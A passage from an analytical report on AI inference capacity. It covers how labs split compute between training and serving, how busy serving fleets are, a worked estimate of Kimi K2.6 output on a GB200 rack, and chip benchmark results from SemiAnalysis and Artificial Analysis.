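| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

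The share changes over time. At OpenAI it roughly doubled in a year. At Anthropic, the part spent on paying customers fell from 44% in the first half of 2025 to 27% a year later, even though revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had, so weak demand doesn't explain the fall.

The share of spending also only approximates the share of chips, because compute prices vary. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on short-term rentals, which cost much more than the same compute under multi-year contracts. If the company rented those chips mainly to meet customer demand, the share of its spending that went to serving customers that quarter will overstate the share of chips that served them.

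### Why a lab might spend equally on training and inference

There is a theoretical argument for splitting compute about evenly between training and inference. A developer can improve answers by training a better model or by using more compute each time the model runs, such as by letting it reason longer. Suppose that with ten times the training compute, the model needs only a tenth of the inference compute to match the same quality. Quality then depends on the product of the two amounts, and the cheapest way to reach a given product is to make them equal. A lab that spends $9 billion on training and $1 billion on inference could get the same quality with $3 billion on each, saving $4 billion.

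More generally, if quality depends on T^a × I^b, where T is training spending and I is inference spending, the total is lowest when:

> T ÷ I = a ÷ b

The result doesn't require an exact one-for-one trade between training and inference compute. If ten times the training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of only about three, the best share for inference is two thirds. If it cuts inference compute by a factor of 100, the best share is one third.

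One problem with the argument is that it is unclear what counts as training. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs, much less than the $1.8 billion it spent on inference, but it spent $5 billion on research and training as a whole, much more than on inference. Experiments are also hard to fit into the formula because their results may only benefit later models.

Timing explains part of the mismatch. Labs pay for research now and serve the resulting model later, when they are much larger. If each year's research spending equals the next year's inference spending, and both grow by a factor g each year, the inference share within any one year is:

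> 1 ÷ (1 + g)

With threefold growth, this share is 25%, close to OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in early 2026. Comparing one year's research with the next year's inference also works better than comparing them within a year. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and a little over $8 billion on inference in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.4 billion to $3.0 billion on inference in the first half of 2026. But OpenAI also grew fast in 2025, and its share that year was about half, so growth can't be the whole explanation.

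The argument also depends on a lab being able to buy as much compute as it wants. Anthropic couldn't, so its split partly reflects how it rationed scarce compute. The argument doesn't apply to a cloud company that runs someone else's freely downloadable model, since that company pays for inference and none of the training. It is therefore a reason to expect large labs to stay between a quarter and two thirds, but it doesn't give a worldwide share.

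### How busy a serving fleet is

Chips assigned to serving don't run at full load all day. Epoch AI counts the chips available to each lab but doesn't model how busy they are, and operators rarely publish utilization figures for a whole fleet.

Demand follows the working day, so a fleet that can handle the busiest hour has spare chips at night. Users in different time zones use some of this spare capacity, as do batch jobs, whose results customers will accept hours later for a lower price.

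Operators also need slack at the peak itself, because requests arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is the load divided by the spare capacity, measured in units of the time one request takes:

> 50% load: 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 request's time
>
> 90% load: 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 requests' time

A large pool of chips does far better than this because random bursts mostly cancel out across thousands of users. But operators split their fleets by model and region, and a news event or product launch can send many users to the same model at once. A company that has promised fast responses therefore has to keep some spare capacity.

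Failures matter more for large models because many chips work as a unit. If each chip is available 99.9% of the time and a model needs all 72 in a rack, the model can run only 93% of the time (0.999^72). Spare chips and quick restarts recover some of the loss.

As an illustration, take a fleet whose average load is 65% of its peak load, with 15% more chips than the peak requires and 5% of chips out of service:

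> 65% ÷ 1.15 × 95% ≈ 54%

A lab can keep more of its chips busy by giving idle serving chips to researchers at night. Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool, which makes this easier. The accounts may then already assign those night hours to research, in which case deducting idle nights as well would count them twice. Adjusting for slow responses could also cause double counting. The rate per chip depends on how efficiently the hardware handles requests and should already reflect the speed each user needs, so the busy fraction should cover only idle hours, headroom and failures.

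### The usable fraction

No published source combines these factors for the whole world, so the three cases below are an original estimate. They give the fraction of running compute that serves language models to users, after allowing for idle time. Each case adds the five labs, with 38% of running compute, to everyone else, with 62%:

> Low: (38% × 27% + 62% × 10%) × 40% ≈ 7%
>
> Middle: (38% × 40% + 62% × 25%) × 60% ≈ 18%
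>
> High: (38% × 50% + 62% × 50%) × 80% ≈ 40%

The labs' inference shares of 27%, 40% and 50% come from the spending figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's and SpaceXAI's shares may well be lower. The shares for everyone else (10%, 25% and 50%) are guesses because nobody has broken down what those chips do, and the busy fractions are also judgements.

At the end of 2025, 16 million H100-equivalents were running. The middle case corresponds to about 2.9 million of them working at their full usable rate, the low case to 1.1 million, and the high case to 6.4 million.

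The labs' inference share is the best-documented input, but it affects the estimate least. The middle result rises only from 15% to 21% when that share goes from 27% to 50%. It rises from 13% to 28% when the share for everyone else goes from 10% to 50%, and from 12% to 25% when the busy fraction goes from 40% to 80%. A survey of what cloud customers do with their chips would therefore improve the estimate more than another prospectus from a leading lab.

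## Calculating how many tokens a rack can produce

An analyst can estimate a rack's token output from the chips' published speeds and the model's published dimensions. Epoch AI used this method in May 2026 to estimate that a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 produces 400,000 output tokens per second. Epoch's main example is a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Some of its published figures are inconsistent with one another, but anyone can recalculate them because the model's dimensions are public.

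### The model and the rack

Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Its developer, Moonshot AI, reports in *Kimi K2.6* that the model has 384 experts and that each token passes through 8 of them plus one that all tokens share. Of the 1 trillion weights, 32 billion are active for any one token. The model therefore needs as much memory as a trillion-weight model that uses every weight for each token, but only about a thirtieth of the arithmetic.

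NVIDIA lists 13.4 terabytes of HBM and a total memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second for the 72-chip rack. The rack's arithmetic speed is 720 PFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, where one PFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 5 PFLOP/s per chip with 8-bit numbers, or 360 PFLOP/s for the rack. Epoch AI assumes the 4-bit rate for arithmetic on the model's weights and the 8-bit rate for attention.

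### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Attention is the part of a model in which each token draws on the tokens before it. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with all the earlier keys to calculate a weight for each earlier token, then uses those weights to mix the values. Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so the system keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

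Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the input and fills the KV cache. The chips can process the input tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. In decode, the model writes the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. At every decode step, the chips have to read the weights from memory again, along with the request's whole KV cache.

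Kimi K2.6 keeps its cache small with a technique called multi-head latent attention, or MLA, which stores a compressed summary in place of the full keys and values. From the dimensions that SemiAnalysis lists, each token needs 576 numbers in each of 61 layers. At one byte per number:

> 576 × 61 ≈ 35 kilobytes per token

### The longer of two times

Each stage needs both arithmetic and the movement of data, and the chips can do the two at once. Both Epoch AI and Erdil therefore assume that a stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

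> Time = the longer of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Take prefill first. Each active weight costs one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token needs 64 billion operations:

> 64 billion × 8,000 tokens ÷ 720 PFLOP/s = 0.71 milliseconds

Attention adds about 2.5 million operations for every earlier token that a token looks back at. Over an 8,000-token input, the average token has 4,000 others before it:

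> 2.5 million × 4,000 × 8,000 ÷ 360 PFLOP/s = 0.22 milliseconds

The sum is 0.93 milliseconds, which Epoch AI rounds to 1. If the rack handles B requests together, prefill takes about B milliseconds of arithmetic. Moving the data takes much less time, because the rack has to read the 500 gigabytes of weights only once for the whole group:

> 500 gigabytes ÷ 576 terabytes per second = 0.87 milliseconds

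So arithmetic limits prefill, and by a wide margin once there are more than a few requests.

In decode, by contrast, the rack spends more time reading memory than doing arithmetic. Reading all the weights still takes 0.87 milliseconds, but the rack produces only one token per request from each read. Each request's cache holds about 8,500 tokens on average, or 0.3 gigabytes, which takes another 0.0005 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic takes only about 0.0003 milliseconds per request. A lone request needs only its own experts, so the rack can skip most of the weights, but reading still takes about 100 times as long as the arithmetic.

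### Batching

The remedy is batching, which means serving many requests together so that they share each reading of the weights. Batching makes AI services much cheaper to run at large scale than at small scale. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an early example with a model of 1.6 trillion 8-bit weights spread over 20 H100s. Reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one user takes 0.05 milliseconds, so with one user the chips use about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. With 100 users they could use up to 20%.

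Experts complicate this a little, because different requests need different ones. Erdil gives a formula for the share of experts that a batch uses, assuming that each token picks its experts at random. With 8 experts out of 384, it is:

> Share of experts read = 1 − (47/48)^B

Ten requests use 19% of the experts and 100 requests use 88%. Beyond 100 requests, the rack reads nearly all 500 gigabytes at every step, so each added request reduces the number of gigabytes read per token.

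The batch should grow until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, Erdil puts this point at:

> Batch size = bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

With 4-bit weights on the GB200 rack, this comes to about 310 requests. Kimi K2.6 uses each weight for only one token in 31 on average, so it needs 31 times as many requests, or almost 10,000. That figure leaves out attention and assumes the rack only decodes. A rack that also processes inputs can use its spare arithmetic capacity with far fewer requests.

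### Overlapping prefill with decode

Writing a 1,000-token reply takes 1,000 decode steps. For B requests, reading the weights over those steps takes 868 milliseconds and reading the caches takes 0.5B milliseconds. If the rack finished prefill before it started decode, a full cycle would take B + 869 + 0.5B milliseconds. The memory would be mostly idle during prefill, and most of the arithmetic units would be idle during decode.

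Chunked prefill avoids this waste. The system cuts the next batch's inputs into pieces and processes a piece during each decode step, while the chips are waiting for data anyway. The cycle then takes as long as the total arithmetic or the total data movement, whichever is longer. Epoch AI's formula is:

> Cycle = the longer of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

The two are equal at a batch of about 870. The table applies the formula to several batch sizes and assumes perfect hardware, so all the speeds are too high.

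| Requests at once | Length of cycle | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 seconds | 667,000 | 333 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 seconds | 667,000 | 35 |

Increasing the batch size produces more tokens up to 870 requests. Beyond that, arithmetic speed limits output, and adding requests only makes each one take longer. At 870 requests, overlapping the stages produces two thirds more tokens than running them one after the other.

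The coefficient of 1.5 in the formula's 1.5B term looks too high. It allows 1 millisecond per request for prefill and 0.5 for the arithmetic of decode, but Epoch AI's derivation gives 0.3 for decode. Epoch AI labels the 0.3 as the time for a single step, but the value fits all 1,000 steps. Recalculating from the model's dimensions gives 0.93 for prefill and 0.29 for decode, or 1.22 in total. With that value, output levels off at about 820,000 tokens per second when B reaches about 1,200 requests.

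Epoch AI also gives two results for its full model before calibration, 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another. Both should be lower than the short formula suggests, because the full model treats attention more carefully. Chunked prefill works well for arithmetic on the weights, which all requests share, but each request has its own cache, so the chips have to handle attention separately, and part of that time adds to the total. This doesn't explain the 5% difference between the two figures, but that difference matters less than the choice between 610,000 and 820,000.

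Another simplification, assuming that all the arithmetic on the weights runs at 4-bit speed, could matter as much. According to SemiAnalysis, the published model stores only its main experts as 4-bit numbers and leaves attention, the shared expert and some other parts at higher precision. Based on the model's listed dimensions, those parts hold about 11 billion of the 32 billion active weights. If they ran at the rack's 16-bit speed, the arithmetic on the weights would take twice as long as Epoch AI assumes. An operator can convert more of the model to 4 bits, but then has to check that the answers don't get worse.

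Operators can also avoid the clash between prefill and decode by running them on different chips. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports tests on a GB200 rack in which groups of four chips handled prefill and, in the largest runs, groups of 8 or 16 handled decode. Kimi K2.5 is the previous version of the model and has the same architecture.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding produces more than one token each time the chips read the weights. A small, fast draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Checking, like prefill, is quick because the tokens are already there and the chips can process them in parallel.

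Erdil notes that the method produces text with exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written each token. Suppose the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p. The system keeps the token if p is at least as large as q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p ÷ q. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement for the rejected token, favouring tokens to which the draft model had given too little probability.

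If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the draft model makes n guesses at a time, Erdil's formula for the average gain is:

> Tokens per pass = (1 − a^n) ÷ (1 − a)

Erdil found acceptance rates of 70% to 90% among models in the Llama family. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a draft model that guesses seven tokens at a time for the successor to Kimi K2.6. With seven guesses, the large model would produce about three tokens per pass at 70% acceptance, about four at 80%, and about five at 90%. Some newer models have built-in modules that make the guesses, so they need no separate draft model.

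Speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic. If the large model checks seven tokens and keeps four, the work on the other three is wasted. This does no harm while the arithmetic units would otherwise be waiting for data, but it takes up useful capacity when they are busy. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple the rate of decode at a given batch size but raise total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because prefill gets no faster. In the short formula, cutting the reading by two thirds lowers the batch size at which output levels off from 870 to about 220, without raising the maximum output. For a rack with plenty of requests, speculative decoding therefore speeds up replies more than it increases the number of tokens produced.

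Erdil's results for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s are similar. Speculative decoding raises the speed for each user from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost per token rises by only 12%.

### Speed for each user against total output

The formula leaves out the time that chips spend exchanging results with each other, which is central to Erdil's model, so it overstates how fast a rack can serve each user. In the table of batch sizes, 870 users each get 767 tokens per second with no loss of total output, but no rack does this with such a large model.

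Spreading a model over more chips shortens the reading, because each chip holds a smaller part of the weights. But the chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and this takes longer when more chips take part. In its simplest form, Erdil's model is:

> Time per token = exchanges per token × time per exchange + the longer of (reading time, arithmetic time)

Adding chips shortens the time spent reading memory but lengthens the time spent on exchanges between chips, so at some point another chip slows the model down. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, this simple calculation gives a maximum of 234 tokens per second, reached with 26 chips. Going faster on the same kind of chip would require a technique such as speculative decoding. Doubling the memory bandwidth would cut the time per token by only about 20%, because the exchanges would take as long as before.

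The simple version also implies that a conventional model's top speed falls with the square root of its size, so a model with four times the weights runs half as fast. Google's published results for three sizes of its PaLM model fit this well. The best times per token were 4 milliseconds for 8 billion weights, 13 milliseconds for 62 billion and 32 milliseconds for 540 billion.

The simple version implies, too optimistically, that the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Erdil's full model adds limits on how much data the network can carry, which makes the trade-off between speed and cost much steeper. Chips exchange more data as the batch grows, so an operator who wants fast replies has to keep batches small, and each reading of the weights then produces fewer tokens.

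Tests on real racks also show a steep trade-off between speed per user and total output. For the Kimi K2 family on a GB200 rack, SemiAnalysis reports 8,980 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 64 tokens per second, 1,545 when each gets 103, and 733 when each gets 141. Roughly doubling the speed for each user therefore cuts output per chip to about a twelfth.

How far operators go along this curve depends on what customers will pay for. To match the speeds that commercial services offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with about the third power of its speed, so a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. This is a crude way to infer preferences, and it comes from a time when people read most of the output as it appeared. Still, if customers value speed anywhere near that much, operators will run their racks well below maximum output.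 Epoch AI's minimum of 35 tokens per second for each user is reasonable for estimating capacity, but it assumes that users will accept service that slow.

### Why long inputs cut output so sharply

Epoch AI's estimate of output falls 40-fold when inputs are 16 times longer. Most of the drop beyond 16-fold comes from attention during prefill. Each of the 16 times as many tokens is compared with 16 times as many earlier tokens, so the attention work grows 256-fold (16 × 16). The table gives the time for one request with 1,000 tokens of output, recalculated from the model's dimensions and the rack's full rated speeds.

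| Work for one request | 8,000 tokens in | 128,000 tokens in |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill: arithmetic on weights | 0.71 ms | 11.4 ms |
| Prefill: attention | 0.22 ms | 56.9 ms |
| Decode: all arithmetic | 0.29 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Decode: reading the KV cache | 0.52 ms | 7.8 ms |

The total arithmetic rises from 1.2 to 71 milliseconds, or 58-fold. Batching is no help against this, because each request has its own input to process. The batch at which arithmetic becomes the limit shrinks from about 1,200 requests to 14. (For inputs of 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI gives 130 and the recalculation gives about 250.)

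Memory is a looser limit. A request with 128,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output needs:

> 129,000 × 35 kilobytes ≈ 4.5 gigabytes

After the weights, the rack has 12.9 terabytes left, enough for about 2,800 such requests or about 41,000 of the short ones. The number can be much lower if the operator runs several copies of the model. A group of four chips has 744 gigabytes of memory, so a full copy of the weights leaves 244 gigabytes, enough for 54 long requests. A rack has eighteen of these groups, which together hold about 970 long requests.

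These numbers depend heavily on the model's design. With ordinary uncompressed keys and values, Kimi K2.6 would need about 1.25 megabytes of cache per token instead of 35 kilobytes, and only 80 of the long requests would fit in the rack. Erdil describes a less extreme case, Mistral Large 2, which needs 360 kilobytes per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the model reads 36 gigabytes of cache for every token it writes. At that length, reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights once a batch has more than seven requests.

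MLA uses less memory than ordinary attention but requires more arithmetic. During decode, the system works directly on the compressed cache instead of unpacking it at every step. This takes about 8.5 million operations per earlier token, compared with 2.5 million for ordinary attention. Erdil finds that attention arithmetic can therefore become the bottleneck for MLA models at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

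Moonshot AI took attention's computation into account when it designed the Kimi K2 series. Its models have 64 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism, while the otherwise similar DeepSeek-V3 has 128. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the company's technical report, doubling the heads would have reduced the model's error by only 0.5% to 1.2% but increased the arithmetic by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens. The same figure can be calculated from the model's dimensions. Attention makes up 83% of the operations for the last token of an input that long, and doubling the heads would double those operations.

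Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shrinks the cache further. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of its 93 layers use a form of attention whose memory stays the same size however long the text gets, so only the other 24 have a cache that grows. SGLang, a model-serving software project, puts the cache at about 27 kilobytes per token in 16-bit numbers, or about 27 gigabytes for a million tokens. If all 93 layers used MLA, a million tokens would take 105 gigabytes.

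The change also affects the calculation. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, more than three times as many as K2.6. If both models ran at the same 4-bit and 8-bit speeds, K3's prefill would take about 2.6 times as much computing time as K2.6's for an 8,000-token input, but slightly less than K2.6's for a 128,000-token input. This comparison ignores the small amount of computation that looking back requires in the 69 other layers. Epoch AI's 40-fold drop is therefore specific to models like K2.6, and nobody outside the leading American labs knows how their models handle long inputs.

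Epoch AI also treats each request as a single exchange, in which the rack has to process the entire input. When serving an agent, a rack that has kept the cache from earlier steps can skip most of the prefill. A 128,000-token context then requires the 7.8 milliseconds of reading during decode but almost none of the 68 milliseconds of prefill.

NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* measured the combined gain from several such methods. It replayed an hour of coding sessions, with contexts of about 200,000 tokens, on 24 GB200 chips. The engineers gave prefill and decode to separate chips, sent each request to chips that already held its cache, moved idle caches to other storage, and added speculative decoding. Throughput per chip rose to about three times that of a plain setup, and each user also got faster replies. NVIDIA has an interest in the result because it sells the chips and makes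 the serving software, but a factor of three is plausible given how much prefill a long session would otherwise repeat.

### Fitting the formula to real tests

Real chips fall short of their rated speeds, so Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips, published by SemiAnalysis. It let three numbers vary and chose the values that best predicted how long users waited for the first token and for each later one:

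- 65% of the rated arithmetic speed
- 30% of the rated memory bandwidth
- 5 milliseconds of extra delay at every decode step

These values bring the estimate for the GB200 rack down to 400,000 tokens per second.

A short recalculation comes close to this. A user who gets 35 tokens per second waits 28.6 seconds for 1,000 tokens. The extra delay takes up 5 seconds of that, and reading the weights at 30% of the rated bandwidth takes 2.9. The remaining 20.7 seconds go to reading caches, at 1.73 milliseconds per request:

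> 20.7 seconds ÷ 1.73 milliseconds ≈ 12,000 requests
>
> 12,000 × 35 = 420,000 tokens per second

Arithmetic at 65% efficiency would allow 12,500 requests, so the two limits are nearly equal. This version of the calculation leaves out speculative decoding, which would raise the result, and the separate handling of attention, which would lower it.

For inputs of 128,000 tokens, the same method gives about 7,500 tokens per second for the whole rack, which could serve only 215 requests at a time. Epoch AI's total for all Blackwell chips works out to about 10,000 tokens per second per rack. If the system had already cached the whole input, the rack could serve about 790 such requests at a time and produce 28,000 tokens per second. The spare memory could then hold the caches of agents waiting for a tool to finish.

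The 30% for bandwidth is the least trustworthy of the three fitted numbers. Erdil assumes that chips sustain 75% of their rated memory bandwidth and calculates the time for exchanges between chips separately, whereas Epoch AI's 30% has to cover those exchanges too. A single percentage can't describe both, since the time exchanges take depends on how the operator divides the model and how large the batches are. If the right figure for a full rack were 20%, the recalculated output would fall from 420,000 to 260,000.

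The 5 milliseconds also combine several delays. SemiAnalysis counts about 120 exchanges in each pass through Kimi K2.5. Erdil gives a minimum of 6.8 microseconds for starting an exchange between H100s, and at that rate the exchanges would take 0.8 milliseconds. Most of the rest probably goes to launching thousands of small programs on the chips and waiting for whichever chip has the busiest experts.

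A more basic problem is that the calculation extrapolates well beyond the test data. None of the Kimi tests came close to using a full rack, and the 12,000 simultaneous requests in the recalculation are about three times the number in SemiAnalysis' largest run from April 2026. Before calibration, Epoch AI's model overestimated the test results by a factor of five on average, though by less in the runs with the highest throughput.

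The April tests allow a direct comparison because they used the same kind of rack and nearly the same input and output lengths. SemiAnalysis reports a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per chip, more than twice Epoch AI's 5,500, but that figure must include input tokens. At the peak, 2,048 requests each received 23 tokens per second, or about 47,500 in total. If each chip produced 12,587 output tokens per second, four chips could supply that total, but the test used eight for decode alone. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* also prices its results per million "total tokens".

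One token in nine was output, so the peak was about 1,400 output tokens per second per chip, or 100,000 for a full rack. That is a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. The tests didn't use speculative decoding, which by Epoch AI's reckoning could have raised the result to between 160,000 and 200,000. The remaining gap, a factor of two or more, is the difference between what the formula predicts for a well-tuned rack and what the software could do at the time.

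The software has since improved. In April, the rack produced 231 tokens per second per chip when each user received 141 tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis' newer results, it produces 733 per chip at the same speed per user, though part of that gain may come from speculative decoding. For spring 2026, 100,000 to 200,000 output tokens per second is a safer figure for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, and 400,000 is better treated as a target that the same hardware might reach with better software.

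## Measured serving capacity, chip by chip

The research firms SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis run independent tests of how fast AI chips serve language models. They choose a model and a stream of requests, then raise the number of simultaneous users and plot each chip's total throughput against its speed per user. A single throughput figure is one point on that curve, and it means little without the model, the speed per user and the number format.

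The tests also measure more than the chip. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* includes the server, serving software, number format, cache and scheduler in the system under test. These differ from chip to chip, so a chip with well-tuned software scores higher than an equally good chip without it.

### Fixed-length requests

The older tests in SemiAnalysis' benchmark, InferenceX (InferenceMAX until early 2026), send single requests of a set length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. SemiAnalysis then compares the chips at the same speed per user. Otherwise, as its *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* points out, a chip could win with a throughput it reaches only when service is unusably slow for every user.

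The speed chosen can change the ranking. These are output tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro with 4-bit numbers, from SemiAnalysis:

| Speed for each user | B200 | B300 | AMD MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 tokens per second | 255 | 247 | 91 |
| 100 tokens per second | 117 | 193 | 57 |

The two Nvidia chips produce about the same amount at the lower speed, but the B300 produces 65% more at the higher speed. Their best runs used different serving software, which may explain part of the difference.

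For the GB200 rack, SemiAnalysis' closest figure is 8,980 tokens per second per chip for the Kimi K2 family, at 64 tokens per second per user and with most weights in 4 bits. That figure almost certainly includes input tokens, so output alone would be about 1,000 tokens per second per chip.

MLPerf allows a direct comparison of the GB200 with the GB300. Dividing the totals that NVIDIA lists by the number of chips gives these tokens per second per chip:

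| Model | GB200 rack | GB300 rack | B200 server | B300 server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 6,752 | 8,661 | 7,323 | 8,791 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 12,216 | 14,530 | 11,634 | 13,937 |

The GB300 is 19% to 28% faster than the GB200, although the two count the same in H100-equivalents. The listed results come from tests that fix the accuracy of the answers but not the number format, and that set no minimum speed per user. In these tests, a chip performs almost the same in a linked rack of 72 as in a server of eight. Racks do much better in tests with long contexts and a required speed.

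### Recorded coding sessions

In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, a test that replays the work of coding agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes how the company collected 393 of its own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and removed the content but kept the pattern of repeated text. A program replays the requests on their original schedule, gradually increasing the number of sessions running at once.

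The contexts run up to a million tokens. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. A system with enough memory can read more than 95% of that input from the KV cache.

Memory therefore matters far more here than with short requests. A B300 has 50% more of it than a B200, but the model takes up the same space on both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights need about 800 gigabytes in 4-bit form, which leaves a server of eight chips with:

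> B200: 8 × 180 − 800 = 640 gigabytes
>
> B300: 8 × 270 − 800 = 1,360 gigabytes

The measurements are consistent with this. The B300 server's cache held about 43 million tokens, and the B200 server's about 22 million. With 384 sessions running, the B300s had 91% of the input cached in their own fast memory. The B200s had only 73% with 196 sessions, and fetched almost 20% more from the host computer's slower memory.

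The next table gives AgentX results for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in tokens per second per chip. The 72-token row comes from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, and the other rows come from its *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*. The site's comparisons use 4-bit numbers by default.

| Speed for each user | H200 | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 tokens per second | | 4,015 | 19,064 |
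| 107 tokens per second | 70 | | 11,814 |
| 212 tokens per second | 70 | | 7,811 |
| 318 tokens per second | 70 | | 2,982 |

These are not output tokens. At 107 tokens per second, the GB300 system was serving about 48 sessions, which together could receive at most:

> 48 × 107 ≈ 5,100 output tokens per second

That is less than half the table's figure for a single chip, so the count must include input, most of it from the cache. If Kimi K3's requests had the same proportions as the median DeepSeek request, about one token in 214 was output, and the chip's 11,814 tokens included only 55 output tokens. The true number could easily be twice that, since medians are a poor guide to averages here. Either way, using 11,814 to calculate the world's text output would inflate the answer about a hundredfold.

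The H200 column also warrants caution. At 107 tokens per second, the GB300 leads by a factor of 169, but the H200 system was serving only about one session. The H200 figure is also the same at all three speeds, so it probably comes from a single test run. Quilici and colleagues explain that Kimi K3 is very large for Hopper chips and that the developers of vLLM, the serving software, hadn't put much work into running it on them. The H200 did much better with DeepSeek V4 Pro in 8-bit numbers. Its cost per token was competitive with the B200's at low loads, and it fell behind only when many sessions filled its memory.

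The advantage of a rack over an eight-chip server also depends on the model and the speed. With GLM 5.3 at 148 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 16,193 tokens per second per chip on the GB300 rack, 1.6 times the 9,932 on B300s. With MiniMax M3, servers of either Blackwell generation beat the racks on cost. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, again with 4-bit numbers, the order reverses as speed rises. At 70 tokens per second per user, a token from the GB300 rack cost about a quarter as much as one from B300s, but at 151 it cost 48% more.

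AMD's MI355X is more cost-competitive on agent sessions than its fixed-length results suggest. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4-bit form, served at 50 tokens per second per user, cost 48% more per token on the MI355X than on the B200. With AMD's own serving software, the chip beat the GB300 rack on cost over part of the Kimi K3 curve, though the rack was running vLLM. Quilici and colleagues note that few AI labs want to use AMD's software because it lacks many features.

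Software can change a result as much as a new chip can. On a GB200 system running MiniMax M3, one setup kept sending sessions to chips that didn't hold their cache, so only 28.8% of the input was found in cache when 96% was possible. In another case, SGLang's developers forced the chips to alternate between reading new inputs and writing replies. Output rose by 141%, but the median wait for a first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds, which is far too long for interactive use.

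SemiAnalysis' results can also change a lot between reruns. One of its pages lists the GB300 at 8,047 tokens per second on Kimi K3 when each user gets 50 tokens per second. Another lists 19,064 when each user gets 72, although throughput should fall as the speed for each user rises. The second result is most likely higher because it used newer software.

### Agents per chip and per megawatt

Artificial Analysis launched AA-AgentPerf in June 2026. Its first results were counts of agents, a more intuitive unit than tokens. The sessions come from AI agents fixing problems in public code repositories and are shorter than AgentX's. Inputs average about 27,000 tokens, with a maximum of about 131,000. After each tool call, the simulated agent pauses for as long as a real tool would take, typically about a second.

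Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) sets three levels of service for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Level | Speed that three quarters of requests must reach | Longest wait for a first token, for 95% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the largest number the system can sustain. Dividing that number by the chips' measured power gives agents per megawatt. The measurement covers only the processors and their HBM, so a whole data center would support roughly half as many agents per megawatt.

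At the slowest level, the GB300 rack supported 91,507 agents per megawatt, as Forkast reported. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives lower figures, which presumably belong to a stricter level, probably 60 tokens per second:

| | GB300 rack | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |

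The ratio is smaller per megawatt because the GB300 uses more power. The figures imply about 940 watts for each GB300 and 540 for each H200.

Both ratios probably exaggerate the difference in hardware. Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and the MI355X. It warns that those two may have more room for improvement. The H200 also lacks 4-bit arithmetic, so some of the gap presumably comes from the number format.

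By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis had changed its main measure from a count of agents to a curve of total throughput against speed per request, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Total throughput includes input taken from the cache, so the newer results have the same drawback as AgentX's for estimating how much text chips can write.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

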